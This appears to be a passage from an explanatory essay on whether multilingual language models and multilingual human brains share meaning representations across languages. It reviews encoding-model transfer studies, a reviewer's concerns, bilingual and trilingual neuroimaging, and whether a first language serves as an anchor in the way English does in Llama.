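The method's results depend on the language model as well as the brain. Suppose one entry in a hidden state represents meaning in English, and a weight is fitted to predict English listeners' brain activity from that entry. If the model uses the same entry for Korean, the weight can also predict Korean listeners' brain activity. If the model uses a different entry for Korean, the prediction fails, even if Korean and English listeners have identical brain activity. A successful prediction therefore requires some common structure in both the model and the brain, so the method does not test the two separately.

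The common structure isn't necessarily a hub, either. The study averaged activity over the whole language network, so it can't show that the information comes together in one region, let alone in the anterior temporal lobes. It also provides no evidence about whether models lean toward English.

*Open reviews* (2025), a review of an early version, calls the results compelling overall but raises concerns. Only two or three people represented each language, and the researchers excluded participants whose responses did not match those of others listening to the same language. They also used an English test to locate everyone's language network. This may have favoured areas that respond to both English and the native language, and so exaggerated how much the languages share. The reviewer also asked whether areas involved in higher-level meaning should show even stronger transfer between languages,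 but was unsure whether this was a substantive issue.

In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used language models trained separately on English, Chinese and French instead of a multilingual model. They also used brain scans of native speakers who heard the same story in one of these languages. Weights fitted to brain activity in speakers of one language also predicted activity in speakers of the others, including in areas outside the language network. Joint training of the language model is therefore less likely to be the only reason for the transfer. But since everyone heard the same story, some of the match could come from its suspense or pacing rather than the meaning of individual sentences.

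### Whether a first language acts as an anchor

People who speak several languages are the closest human counterpart to a multilingual model, and their first language could play the role that English plays in Llama. Several studies have found that multilingual people's languages share representations of meaning. In one experiment described in *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients* (2022), people named pictures in Dutch and French. A classifier trained on brain activity from naming in one language could identify the concept a person was naming in the other. It relied on activity in areas toward the back of the brain and in the middle and lower temporal lobe.

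*Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* (2018) summarises two more studies of this kind. In one, people listened to words and judged whether they referred to living things, and classifiers worked across languages in the left anterior temporal lobe, among other areas. In the other, people read words silently, and the reported areas did not include this lobe. The first result fits the hub theory well, but because the locations differed, it remains unclear from these studies where a hub would be.

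Researchers have also recorded from individual neurons in the hippocampus of bilingual people. This structure deep in the temporal lobe is best known for its role in memory and is not the proposed hub. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* (2026) reports that the relationships among concepts were similar in both languages and resembled those in multilingual BERT, although the neurons did not act as one-to-one translators. According to PsyPost's *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages*, English and Spanish use the same neurons, but the brain reads their activity along different axes for each language. This is much like the rotation that aligns separately trained language models, and both support the idea of sharing without making either language the anchor.

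*Neural Assimilation and Accommodation in Trilinguals* (2026), a study of native Chinese speakers who had also learned English and Japanese, comes closer to the question of an anchor. All three languages activated a common core network for word meaning, with additional language-specific activity in areas for visual word forms and mental control. Activity patterns for Chinese were more similar to those for English than to those for Japanese. The researchers attribute this to the structure of the languages, since neither the age of learning nor proficiency fully explained it. Japanese patterns seemed to become more like Chinese ones as proficiency increased, but the trend was not statistically significant.

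If the first language were an anchor, the brain activity of the trilingual participants reading an English word should at some point resemble the pattern for the Chinese word more than the pattern for the English one, as Inequality 2 requires of a language model. The effect should also reverse in native English speakers who later learned Chinese, as it does between Llama-2 and Baichuan-2, so a comparison with that group would be necessary. The similarity between Chinese and English in the trilingual study does not establish either effect.
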